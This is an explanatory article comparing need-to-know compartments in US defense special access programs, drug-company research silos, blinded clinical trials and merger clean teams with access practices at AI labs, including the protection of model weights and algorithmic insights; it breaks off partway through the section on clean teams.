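# Need-to-know compartments and open research in defense, drug companies and AI labs

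## What compartments are and what open research means

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's secrets so that no ordinary member can see all of them. Governments use it for weapons and intelligence work, and drug companies use versions of it for compounds and trial data. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly started without it, because their researchers came from academic machine learning, where people expect to read each other's code and argue about each other's results.

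Northrop built the B-2 stealth bomber at two plants in California, Pico Rivera and Palmdale. Every employee there had a security clearance but could see information about the aircraft only on a "need to know" basis, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Debut of Secret Plane*. Even some of the people running flight tests on Tacit Blue, an earlier Northrop stealth aircraft, lacked full information about the program. "A lot of us didn't know the objectives of the program," a team member named Murray recalled in The War Zone's *Bondo Gave The Secret Tacit Blue Demonstrator Jet Its Smooth Stealthy Skin*. An engineer in a program like this may not know what the people in the next room are doing. By contrast, a machine-learning researcher at an AI company has typically been able to search most of the company's code and run experiments on the same computers as everyone else, although some labs now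 limit sensitive projects to a named list of staff, a practice they call tenting.

Need-to-know is the rule that a person sees information only if a current task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. A compartment is a set of information with its own list of people who may see it. To read someone in is to admit them formally to a compartment, usually after they sign an agreement specific to it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical" grouping that controls access more finely than classification level does. Nonhierarchical means that membership in one compartment gives no access to another, even for someone very senior, whereas a person cleared for Top Secret is also eligible for Secret.

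### Clearance and need-to-know

A clearance records a judgment about a person, while need-to-know is a judgment about a task. Under *Title 50* of the US Code, officials investigate a candidate's background and must find that giving access is clearly consistent with national security. *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) publishes, sets three conditions for access to classified information: an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs to know the information. All three must hold, so an official can refuse access to someone who has passed every investigation.

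An earlier order, the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), draws a finer distinction between a "need for access" to a level of classified information and a need to know specific information at that level. Whoever holds the information decides whether someone needs to know it. Suppose an engineer has a Top Secret clearance and needs access to some Top Secret material for her work on a bomber's landing gear. If she asks for the formula of the bomber's radar-absorbing coating, the holder should refuse, even without any doubt about her honesty, because she doesn't need the formula to work on landing gear.

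The 2009 order also lets officials waive the need-to-know requirement on its own for historical researchers, former presidents and some former senior officials. The duty to protect the information still applies.

These rules also limit secrecy. Executive Order 13526 directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions, and it forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Arrangements stricter than is normal for a classification level, such as special access programs, require a specific justification.

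Need-to-know assumes that somebody can tell in advance what a task requires. This is reasonable for the landing gear, but less so for some research. A researcher trying to find out why a model stopped improving often cannot say which colleague's result would help until she has seen it, and the colleague may not know either. This causes much of the difficulty of bringing compartments into research.

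### Least privilege and insiders

Computer security has its own version of the need-to-know rule, called the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces pages of that paper for a university course. They argued for the principle chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

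Least privilege is broader than need-to-know. It applies to programs as well as people, and it limits what they can do (delete a file, start a job, change a permission) as well as what they can see. For example, an automated tool that only needs to read one project's test results should not be able to read every project's source code.

Both rules matter most when the threat comes from an insider, a person with authorized access who misuses it or whose access someone else misuses. This includes both an engineer who copies designs for a competitor and an honest engineer whose password an intruder has stolen. The two can look identical on the file server because both involve a valid account. A background check may catch the disloyal engineer but does nothing about the stolen password, while limiting what the account can reach helps in both cases.

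Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that an access system deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and said E. Glaser had suggested it in 1965. They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system grants access only by explicit permission and someone configures it wrongly, a legitimate user is refused access and complains, so the error surfaces quickly. If everything is open apart from a list of exclusions, a mistake leaves something open that should be closed, and normal use may never reveal it.

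A company-wide code repository with a few locked folders follows the pattern they warned against. Their security argument is hard to fault, but it treats a wrongful refusal as the safe outcome. In a research group, a refusal takes up someone's afternoon or leads the researcher to give up without asking for access.

### Where the open norm comes from

The best-known account of openness in science comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that science rests on four norms. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Findings belong to the community because they come from collaboration, both within and across generations. Discoverers have no special right to use or dispose of their discoveries. They get recognition instead, which explains why scientists who share their findings still fight bitterly over who was first.

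Secrecy is therefore the opposite of the norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired his talent and modesty but also disapproved, and Aldous Huxley thought such a man selfish and antisocial. Scientists must publish to gain recognition, so following the norm is usually in their own interest.

In the same essay, Merton wrote that fraud was rare in science. He doubted that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought fraud was rare because fellow experts can examine and test the work. He probably underestimated fraud, but his explanation is plausible, and such checking is possible only when other experts have access to the work.

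Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote, did and condemned, but he did not measure how often scientists followed them. Later sociologists proposed counter-norms. Mallick's *Counter Norms* contrasts Merton's norm of sharing findings with secrecy, in which scientists protect their newest findings until they have secured priority, a patent or an application. Merton saw that the norm of sharing conflicts with private ownership of technology. He quoted a US court's view that an invention is the inventor's absolute property and may be kept from the public entirely.

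Machine learning came fairly close to Merton's picture. Its researchers post preprints, which anyone can read before peer review, present their work at large conferences, and often release their code. Companies published their research too. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train systems on human preferences, which became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models more useful. People who built their careers in that period brought its expectations of openness into AI labs.

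They found, and had largely expected, an open research culture there in a narrower sense, where colleagues can see, discuss and reuse each other's work by default. A company can stop publishing altogether and still be open inside. This keeps a good part of what Merton valued, including inspection by other experts, as long as enough of those experts work there. Restricting access between colleagues takes that away as well.

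### What walls limit

Compartments limit what one insider or an intruder with one stolen account can take, but they also limit what colleagues can reuse, check and correct. If a team's data-processing code contains a subtle bug, anyone in an open lab who borrows the code might find it. In a compartment of six people, only those six can find it, and other teams may meanwhile write code for the same job with its own bugs.

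The two effects are hard to separate because thieves and researchers both benefit from connecting results. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals a relationship that the separate facts do not. Similarly, a thief who can read across all of a lab's projects learns which results fit together, and noticing such connections is a large part of a researcher's job. Any compartment that stops the thief from making a connection will sometimes stop the researcher too. How often this happens, and how much it matters compared with the thefts, is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because there is little evidence of prevented thefts and none of ideas that nobody had.

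### Weights and algorithmic insights

AI labs have two kinds of secret to protect, and compartments suit them differently. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, covers the difference most fully.

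A model's weights are a file that a lab can keep on a small number of servers. Staff can use the model through an interface without being able to copy it, so restricting access to the servers interferes relatively little with research. But an insight, such as a training recipe, may exist at once as code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it. A thief could get it by breaking into a computer, stealing the document or steering a conversation with one of those people. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular controls to particular kinds of insight.

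They describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- its size and complexity, since one person can memorize a short trick but not tens of thousands of lines of code;
- how many people need it for their work;
- the medium that holds it, whether code, slides or memory;
- how much an outsider can infer by watching the finished system.

A secret's value does not seem to be related to how easy it is to protect. The transformer's central idea is important and compact, and participants in the RAND workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study consulted 20 specialists, so this is informed opinion rather than a record of actual thefts. Still, the possibility of such leaks is a problem for any plan that relies on protecting a few of the most valuable secrets.

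A thief who steals weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. But an insight can improve every later model the recipient trains. In the report's example, a rival that obtained RLHF before its publication would not have had a finished model, but it could have made each of its own models markedly more usable.

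The gains from such methods are large. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to research the report cites, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. The report's other example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its algorithmic work did help, but its reported $5.6 million exaggerates how much. That figure covered only the computing for a final training run and left out earlier research, and analysts have put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

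Weights and insights are not fully independent, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five levels of protection for insights on top of an existing set for weights, though they accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights against stronger attackers than it does its insights. They make compartmentalization the central principle for insights, and they expect the strictest levels to conflict with productivity more than those for weights do. A lab can protect weights by restricting access to a few machines, but to protect insights it has to restrict what researchers read, whom they talk to and, in the end, where they travel.

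### The order of the decisions

For someone who has to set access rules, or judge another organization's, it makes sense to start with how defense programs and drug companies separate people and what AI researchers can actually see today. The next step is to estimate what losses separation would prevent and how much it would hurt output, morale and recruitment. It makes sense to decide where to put the boundaries only after that, because a badly placed boundary can do most of the harm and provide little of the protection. The exceptions come next, especially the administrators and software tools with access to every compartment, along with ways for outsiders to review the work and for staff to object to it. The overall level of protection comes last, though people often ask about it first.

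## How a defense special access program is set up

A special access program (SAP) is a US classified program with stricter access limits than are normal for its classification level. Information in a Secret-level SAP has the same formal classification as other Secret information, but far fewer people may see it. The Defense Department reissued its main rules for SAPs in September 2024 and January 2025. The rules are public, so anyone can read how programs are supposed to be run from proposal to closure.

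### Who may create one

Executive Order 13526 gives the power to create a special access program to six officials and their principal deputies, unless the President authorizes someone else. Four of the six head the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and the other two are the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows a military program if a statute requires it, or if officials find that specific information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that the ordinary safeguards for classified information are not enough.

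The department arranges its SAPs in a tree. Umbrellas at the top group similar secrets, and below them are compartments and then sub-compartments. A person with access at one level normally gets access to everything beneath it. NIST's word "nonhierarchical" therefore describes the relationship between separate branches, but not between levels within a branch.

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the steps for creating a special access program (SAP). An office that wants SAP protection for a technology asks the department's central SAP office to open a project. The requesting office then has 45 days to submit a plan that describes the secret in plain language, explains why ordinary controls are insufficient, recommends whether to admit that the program exists, and gives the conditions for ending it. A working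 group of SAP officials from the military services and the main Pentagon offices reviews the plan.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve a special access program (SAP) that protects anything novel. The central office's director can add information to an existing SAP if the working group agrees. A new umbrella SAP also requires written notice to the congressional defense committees and then a 30-day wait.

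If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project goes to termination unless officials grant a waiver. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default, because inaction ends the extra protection. Ordinary classification can still apply. The deadline keeps temporary restrictions from becoming permanent through lack of review.

### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

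The department admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps the program's technology and methods classified. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret, and people inside the program may not confirm it to outsiders. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one for which the Secretary of Defense has decided that the normal reports to Congress would harm national security.

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, requires those normal reports. By March 1 each year, the Secretary must give the defense committees the department's total budget request for SAPs, along with a brief description of each program, its major milestones and its actual cost in past years. A companion section requires an annual report on "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter form of need-to-know restriction. Without that report, officials could avoid scrutiny by classing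 a program under the lighter restriction.

Members of the defense committees may see every SAP in their committee's jurisdiction except the waived ones. For a waived SAP, the department normally gives access only to the chair, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), the staff directors and one security manager from each committee. Members' personal staff may not see any SAP. When so few people can see a program, few can criticize it, a problem that people associate with the Navy's canceled A-12 attack aircraft.

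### Sensitive Compartmented Information

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a separate system that protects intelligence sources and methods under the Director of National Intelligence, while defense SAPs mostly protect weapons, technologies and operations. SCI is a set of compartments, though people sometimes describe it as a clearance above Top Secret. Access to SCI does not automatically give an analyst access to a SAP, or vice versa.

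The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) lets officials allow SAP discussions in a conference room or private office inside an SCI facility. Everyone in the room must have access to the SAP being discussed. At least one person must also have access to the SCI compartments in use in the facility, and anyone without that SCI access must have an escort. Nobody may print or store SAP material there unless officials have also accredited the space for SAPs.

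### One engineer's request

Suppose the landing-gear engineer from the earlier example moves to the team that repairs the bomber's radar-absorbing coating, and a SAP protects the coating's formula. Someone already in the program must nominate her for access with a program access request that explains why she needs the information. Her company's contract must also authorize SAP work.

The candidate completes a pre-screening questionnaire and explains any "yes" answer. A vetting official then checks that her clearance is current and that she is enrolled in continuous vetting, the government's ongoing check on people with clearances. The official can recommend a closer look but cannot reject her.

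If she answered "no" to every question, the program security officer checks her need to know and forwards the request to an access approval authority, the official who decides on it. If she answered "yes" to any question, the program's government manager judges her need to know, and the security officer consults counterintelligence staff before making a recommendation.

The approver's test depends on the type of program. For Joint Force Integration SAPs, which exist partly to share capabilities across the armed forces, the approver considers whether the candidate could help collaboration and innovation across related programs. For the more restricted Strategic Enabler SAPs, the approver may not consider this. The first test suits research better than plain need-to-know because it allows for potential usefulness, but someone still has to predict that usefulness for each named person.

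Some programs also limit how many people can have access. Officials can set a fixed number of places, called billets, for each organization and job, so the engineer might have to wait for one even if everyone agrees that she needs the formula. A military reservist who also works on the program for a contractor takes up two billets, one for each role.

Once the approver agrees, the engineer signs the program's indoctrination agreement, an enforceable contract with the government. She must sign before she receives a briefing on the program's secrets and how to protect them, and she does not get access if she refuses. Her records go into a central database, which serves as the access roster.

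The manual describes the nomination process as "timely" but sets no deadline for approving a person. A proposed program lapses if it gets no decision within 210 days, but an engineer's request for access can remain pending for longer. The omission is odd because the time she spends idle is one of the system's more visible drawbacks and would be easy to measure.

If the approver turns a nominee down, the official who nominated her receives the reasons and can try again with more facts. A federal employee who loses access later can also lose the job, and sometimes has to guess at the reason, according to Dan Meyer, a lawyer quoted in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for 'Special Access Program' appeals*. The article reported that a January 2026 Air Force memo ended in-person and online hearings for people appealing denials of SAP access. Officials now decide these appeals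 from documents alone, which an Air Force spokesperson said would save money and time.

### Rooms, networks and read-outs

Apart from the arrangement for SCI facilities, staff may discuss, handle and store SAP material only in accredited rooms. Some rooms have tighter limits. For example, staff can discuss material in a SAP working area but not store it there, and they can work on SAP material in a temporary working area for at most 40 hours a month. The department also authorizes separate networks for SAP information, so the engineer cannot send her coating notes from her ordinary office account.

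A code name such as Tacit Blue lets people refer to a program without describing it. Pentagon officials coordinate program names and abbreviations with the intelligence agencies to avoid duplicates. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2013) covers the control markings that staff put on documents.

The program security officer is responsible for all of the program's security, confirms each year that staff have inspected the rooms, and reviews the repair of any fault every 30 days until it is fixed. The engineer must report a foreign vacation at least 30 days ahead, and a visit to a foreign embassy in the United States counts as foreign travel. She may also have to take a random polygraph test. Officials suspend her access immediately if she refuses, but they may not grant or deny access based on a routine polygraph alone.

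When she no longer needs access, a security officer reads her out, which the manual calls debriefing. She returns all program material, identifies the safes and other containers she could open, and learns what she may put on her résumé. Her original agreement still binds her unless the government releases her in writing. The department also reads out people who are away for more than 180 days, including on parental leave, unless they still need the information where they are.

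These rules let an inspector check whether need-to-know is being enforced. Most companies can revoke a departing employee's password, but they would struggle to list every project she could see and every reminder she received. The drawback is that each change of job creates paperwork for several people.

### What the official figures cover

Few public figures exist on the cost of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* cites an Information Security Oversight Office estimate that security classification cost $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009. The estimate excludes the intelligence agencies, and it covers classification in general, so it does not show what SAPs cost. It also leaves out the work that people could not do because they lacked access.

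The annual SAP report gives the cost of each program, but it goes to the congressional committees. A rough public figure exists for space control, which means protecting US satellites and countering an opponent's. The National Security Space Association, an industry group, calculated that about $19.4 billion of the $21.6 billion the Space Force requested for space control in fiscal year 2027, or about 90 percent, was "opaque" or classified, according to Defense Daily's *Space Control Budget More Than Doubles*. That figure covers more than SAPs, and it includes the cost of the programs themselves as well as the cost of keeping them secret.

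### Over-classification

Officials over-classify when they protect information more strictly than its sensitivity justifies. They have an incentive to do so because an official who protects information too loosely may have to answer for a leak, while the people harmed by over-classification often never learn what they missed.

Under the 2024 rules, officials must review every SAP each year to see whether it still needs the extra protection, and whoever proposes one must state when it should end. But when a program closes, officials can archive its information, which keeps the SAP restrictions on material the department no longer actively uses.

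Senior Pentagon officials evidently think the wider classification system still works badly. In October 2026 they launched a pilot program to manage classification with AI. In a memo, they blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). This admission carries some weight because their department runs the system, but it is not a measurement, and officials promoting a new tool have a reason to describe the old procedures harshly.

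### Duplicate programs and missing knowledge

Two teams in separate unacknowledged programs can solve the same problem without finding out. Under the Department of Defense instruction, officials are to group similar secrets into a single SAP, and oversight authorities are responsible for preventing overlap, but someone still has to notice the overlap. Each year the Deputy Secretary approves a list of positions whose holders can see every defense SAP. People in these broad jobs probably don't know the work well enough to see, for example, that two coatings rely on the same chemistry. The engineers who would see it usually have access to only one of the two programs.

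Commanders have a similar problem, because they cannot plan around a weapon they don't know about. Officials must now tell the planners at the combatant commands, which run US military operations, about a SAP capability as soon as they expect it to have an operational effect within 36 months. Commanders need separate authority to plan with the weapon, and officials must start that process no later than 18 months before the capability is due to enter service, or as soon as tests show that it works, whichever comes first. The Department of Defense allows waivers here too.

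A company needs a government sponsor with an identified need for classified work before it can seek access, but without access it may not know what the government needs. ExecutiveGov's *SSC’s COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES* describes an effort the Space Force announced in October 2026 to guide companies and their sponsors through the process. ACES builds on an earlier project by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that supported 19 companies. It should help firms that already have a sponsor, but it does little for a firm with useful technology that no official has thought to ask about.

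### Lowering the walls around space programs

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a policy at the end of 2023 that discourages special access status for space programs, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). It replaced a policy with origins about 20 years earlier, which Assistant Secretary John Plumb said no longer suited current conditions. Officials hoped the change would open programs to more allies and companies.

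Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the Space Force had deployed weapons in orbit. According to DefenseScoop's *Meink* (2026), this was the first time a Pentagon official had confirmed that US space-based weapons exist. But confirming that a weapon exists does not give more engineers or allies access to its program, and most of the space control budget for the following year was still hidden.

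## Project silos, blinded trials and clean teams in drug companies

Drug companies also limit what their own staff can see, but for more varied reasons than the Pentagon. They separate discovery projects so that rivals cannot copy a compound before a patent covers it. During a clinical trial, they hide the results so far from the people who conduct it, because even honest staff could bias the outcome if they knew them. When two competitors plan a merger, antitrust law gives each a strong reason to let only a few people see the other's prices and plans before the deal closes.

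### Compounds, codes and notebooks

A discovery project usually starts from a target, such as a protein that a disease depends on. Chemists make compounds, biologists run tests (assays) to measure how strongly each one acts on the target, and the chemists use the results to decide what to make next. The structure of a promising compound is the most sensitive item, because a competent chemist can often work out from it how to make the compound. The assay results are also valuable because they show which changes to the molecule helped. Prosecutors have accused drug-company scientists of stealing this kind of information.

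Companies seldom publish their access settings, and practice varies. In a common arrangement, chemists enter every new compound in a central registry, which assigns it a code consisting of a company prefix and a serial number. Pfizer's antiviral nirmatrelvir, for example, was first called PF-07321332. A biologist or an outside testing laboratory can take a tube labeled with that code, run the assay and file the result without ever seeing the structure. Only someone with permission to open the project's registry records can match the code to a structure. Companies can set similar permissions on electronic lab notebooks, so that a chemist's teammates can read her notebook but someone in another disease area has to ask for access.

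A compound's code name is weak protection by itself. Sildenafil, which Pfizer sold as Viagra, began as UK-92,480, and the prefix pointed to the company's British laboratory. Anyone who can search the whole compound registry can look up what a code refers to, so the registry's permissions matter far more than the naming scheme.

Project silos in drug companies are less strict than the compartments around a stealth coating. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so a structure has to stay secret for a few years at most. Teams also share compounds more freely than the reasoning behind them. Companies test much of their compound collection against each new target, because a molecule that one team abandoned may suit another team's protein.

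### GlaxoSmithKline's smaller and smaller units

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British company formed by a merger in 2000, has publicly reorganized its researchers several times. It first split its large research departments into units called Centers of Excellence for Drug Discovery. According to In Vivo's *GSK Tries to Mimic Real-World Biotech*, each had about 300 to 400 scientists and took drugs in its therapeutic area from discovery to proof of concept, the first good evidence that a drug works in patients. The centers competed with one another. By November 2003 there were six, and that month Outsourcing-Pharma's *GSK sets up biopharma research centre* (2003) reported a seventh, for biopharmaceuticals.

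GSK's managers wanted research teams to behave like entrepreneurial biotech companies. They do not seem to have been aiming for secrecy between teams, so the case is better evidence about small units than about need-to-know compartments.

In February 2003 GSK's chief executive, J.P. Garnier, told investors that about three times as many new compounds would enter Phase II trials that year as when the program began, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK R&D Initiative Sees Early Success* (2003). Phase II is usually the first test of whether a drug works. According to In Vivo's *R&D Productivity at GSK?* (2004), it was too early to judge the program, and a lot could go wrong before the pipeline matured in 2008.

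By then, new approvals had stalled for a decade at about two product line extensions a year, according to BioWorld's *Back to the future as GSK hopes to boost innovation*. Neither figure shows whether the centers worked, because a count of compounds entering Phase II doesn't account for those that fail there, and most drugs that reached the market before 2008 would have started out before the centers existed.

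Andrew Witty, who became chief executive in May 2008, divided the centers further into what GSK called discovery performance units. Chemistry World's *GlaxoSmithKline is splitting its research into small, highly focussed teams* described units of five to 80 scientists, each unit working on a single biological pathway and competing for funds. A spokesperson told PharmaTimes that the change was not an admission of failure (*Drug Performance Units are an evolutionary step, says GSK*, 2008).

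After three years the company reviewed its 38 units, closed three and added four. BioSpace's *GlaxoSmithKline to Cut 3 Discovery Performance Units* reported that the estimated financial return on research had risen from 11 to 12 percent in two years, against a target of 14 percent. Citeline's *How GSK Is Driving Early Stage Research In Its DPUs* reported that the units had also moved 27 drug programs into late-stage development, and linked the change in culture to shared workspaces, bonuses and career support.

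A one-point rise in a company's estimate of its own returns is weak evidence about the effect of unit size, and GSK was making other changes that could have raised the figure. GSK said in written evidence to the UK Parliament that it had moved spending toward late-stage drugs, contracted out parts of early discovery and stopped development in areas with low returns. Statistical studies that compare many drug programs are a better guide to how unit size affects output.

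In 2011 GSK replaced the larger centers, which had handed drugs over to separate development centers for the expensive later trials, but kept small teams. According to In Vivo Blog's *CEDD Is Dead, Long Live TAU* (2011), research chiefs Moncef Slaoui and Patrick Vallance wanted "full visibility" from discovery through to registration and reimbursement, so that what insurers and health services would pay for could influence which discovery projects went ahead. They evidently thought that dividing scientists by pathway was tolerable, but that separating a drug's discovery from its later development kept useful knowledge from the people choosing projects.

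### Why a sponsor should not see its own interim results

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Under good practice, staff at the sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, also do not see interim comparisons of the two groups, made before the trial ends.

If a trial's staff learn that the drug group has had fewer heart attacks so far, doctors may try harder to keep patients on the drug, recruiters may look for a different sort of patient, and the company's statisticians may choose an analysis that suits the trend. This can bias the result even if everyone is honest. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, warns of this bias and says that the people running or sponsoring a trial rarely need interim comparisons between the groups.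 The agency counts data as unblinded once someone sorts them into group A and group B, even without saying which group got the drug. This is sensible, since a familiar side effect could easily reveal which group is which.

Early results are also unreliable. If a drug does nothing and analysts test the accumulating data five times at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one test looks like a success. Statisticians correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence in the early tests. Investors and executives who hear an early number usually don't make this correction.

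### The monitoring committee and its statistician

Because the drug may be killing people, sponsors appoint an independent data monitoring committee of outside experts to review the accumulating data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. An outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health first proposed formal committees in 1967, arguing that people close to a trial could not be fully objective about it. Members should have no part in designing or running the trial, and no significant financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee.

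A separate statistician prepares the unblinded reports. The FDA thinks this person should ideally work outside both the sponsor and the committee, and should stay out of any discussion about changing the trial. But the statistician also has to know the trial well enough to notice anything odd, and the FDA acknowledges in its guidance that these aims conflict.

Committee meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, sponsor representatives and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality with the committee. Then they leave, and only the committee and the statistician stay for the comparison between groups. The FDA recommends separate minutes for the two sessions. Often the sponsor learns only that the committee recommends continuing the trial as designed.

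If the committee recommends a change, it should disclose only what the sponsor needs to decide. A speaker at FDA's (2001) public meeting on these committees said that a sponsor asking whether a trial has a 60 percent chance of success needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 60 percent, and doesn't need the data.

Most of the rules on data monitoring committees and interim results are advisory. US regulations require sponsors to minimize bias, but they require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, also gives advice. Its E9 guideline on statistics advises sponsors to keep interim analyses completely confidential and everyone who conducts the trial blind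 to them. Its E6 guideline on good clinical practice advises committees to have written procedures and keep records of their meetings.

The FDA also warns against making data monitoring committees too independent, because the researchers who know a field best have usually worked with the companies in it. It therefore allows contact between the committee and the sponsor, but limits the data, sessions and topics involved. The sponsor still makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial on the committee's advice.

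### How a leak ended the LIGHT trial

Contrave, an obesity drug from the small biotech company Orexigen, combines naltrexone and bupropion. Two earlier obesity drugs had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart, and Contrave slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate. The FDA therefore required a trial, LIGHT, to measure heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The trial enrolled 8,910 patients. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) explains its two-stage design.

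The trial measured the hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so 2.0 means double the rate. After about a quarter of the planned 378 events, Orexigen could seek approval if the data ruled out a ratio of 2.0. The trial would then continue to the end to test whether the data also ruled out 1.4. The plan required keeping the first result secret while the trial went on.

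The Ninth Circuit's *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), an appeals court opinion in an investor lawsuit, recounts the investors' allegations about how Orexigen handled a trial's interim results. The company had agreed that only staff who needed the results for its FDA filings would see them. In November 2013 the monitoring committee gave Orexigen the results, which were surprisingly good, with 41 percent fewer events on the drug. When the trial's administrators asked who knew the results, Orexigen listed more than 100 people with a financial interest in the trial. The New England Journal of Medicine's blog reported that the list included people outside the company (NEJM 2015).

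The FDA made four executives sign an agreement not to disclose the results again and required a new trial of Contrave's effects on the heart. It still approved the drug in 2014, partly based on the interim analysis.

In July 2014 Orexigen put the results in a confidential patent application, and later asked the patent office to publish it. When the office did so in March 2015, Orexigen described the results in a filing to the US securities regulator. Its share price closed at $7.64, up 32 percent from $5.79 the day before. Later that month, according to the complaint, the trial's academic steering committee told Orexigen that the benefit had disappeared and voted unanimously to stop the trial.

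The counts that Nissen and colleagues published show how misleading the first look was:

| Point in the trial | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis, 94 events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| Second analysis, 192 events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| Between the two analyses, 98 events | 43 | 55 | not reported |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that patients on the drug had more events than patients on placebo during the second period. By the last patient contact, after 243 events, the ratio had reached 0.95. The committee ran its second analysis before the patent appeared, so the publicity cannot explain the reversal. Chance probably explains most of the early benefit. Much of that benefit came from cardiovascular deaths, and nearly all of that difference was among patients who had already stopped taking the drug.

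Because the trial ended early, it could not rule out a ratio of 1.4, and a replacement would take at least three to four years. Patients were already taking the drug by then. Nissen was not a neutral source, since he chaired the steering committee and had publicly fallen out with Orexigen, but the numbers don't depend on his view of the company.

The failure began with the access list. Orexigen's agreement limited access to the results by purpose but not by number, and more than 100 people learned them. A fixed number of places, like the billets in some defense programs, would have forced someone to choose who got access.

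The list of people who knew the results should also have excluded chief executive Michael Narachi. PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself* suggested that he would have felt a duty to shareholders to seek a patent, even though doing so endangered the trial. He could not have faced that conflict if he hadn't known the results. In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require full safety studies before approval. That would delay other companies' drugs as well.

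### Why merging rivals need clean teams

A clean team is a small walled-off group that may see a rival's or partner's sensitive data and pass on only approved summaries. Suppose one drug company plans to buy another, and both sell an asthma inhaler. The buyer reasonably wants to know what the seller's inhaler earns and whether its next one is likely to work. But the companies remain competitors until the deal closes, and it may collapse. If the buyer's sales managers learn what each hospital group pays the seller, they no longer have to guess how low to bid. If its research managers learn that the seller's next inhaler is two years late, they have less reason to hurry with their own.

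In a March 2018 post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that exchanging prices, costs and strategic plans can help rivals coordinate and can be evidence of an illegal agreement under the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. Joint ventures between competitors raise the same concern. A separate statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, makes companies wait for government review before they complete certain deals, and a buyer that takes control too early commits "gun jumping". Ordinary due diligence is legal, but problems arise when detailed commercial information reaches people who could use it to compete less hard.

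Merging companies can break the law by exchanging information even when the merger itself is legal. In the 2013 case of Bosley, a hair-transplant company, the FTC charged that the chief executives of two merging firms had repeatedly swapped details of future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The agency did not challenge the merger.

### How a clean team works

The companies first sign an agreement that says which information is restricted, who may see it and what may leave the team. For example, Advanced Medical Solutions' *Clean Team Agreement* (2026), from a UK takeover, covers a team of outside competition lawyers, regulatory lawyers and economists. They may send the bidder advice and reports, but only if the bidder cannot "deduce or calculate" the restricted information from them.

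Next, outside lawyers vet each member, including anyone who joins later. FTC staff would exclude everyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning, and K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) adds sales and customer selection to the list. This excludes some of the best-qualified people. The buyer's head of respiratory research, for example, may be the best judge of a rival's inhaler but also decides what her own company develops next. Companies often hire consultants instead.

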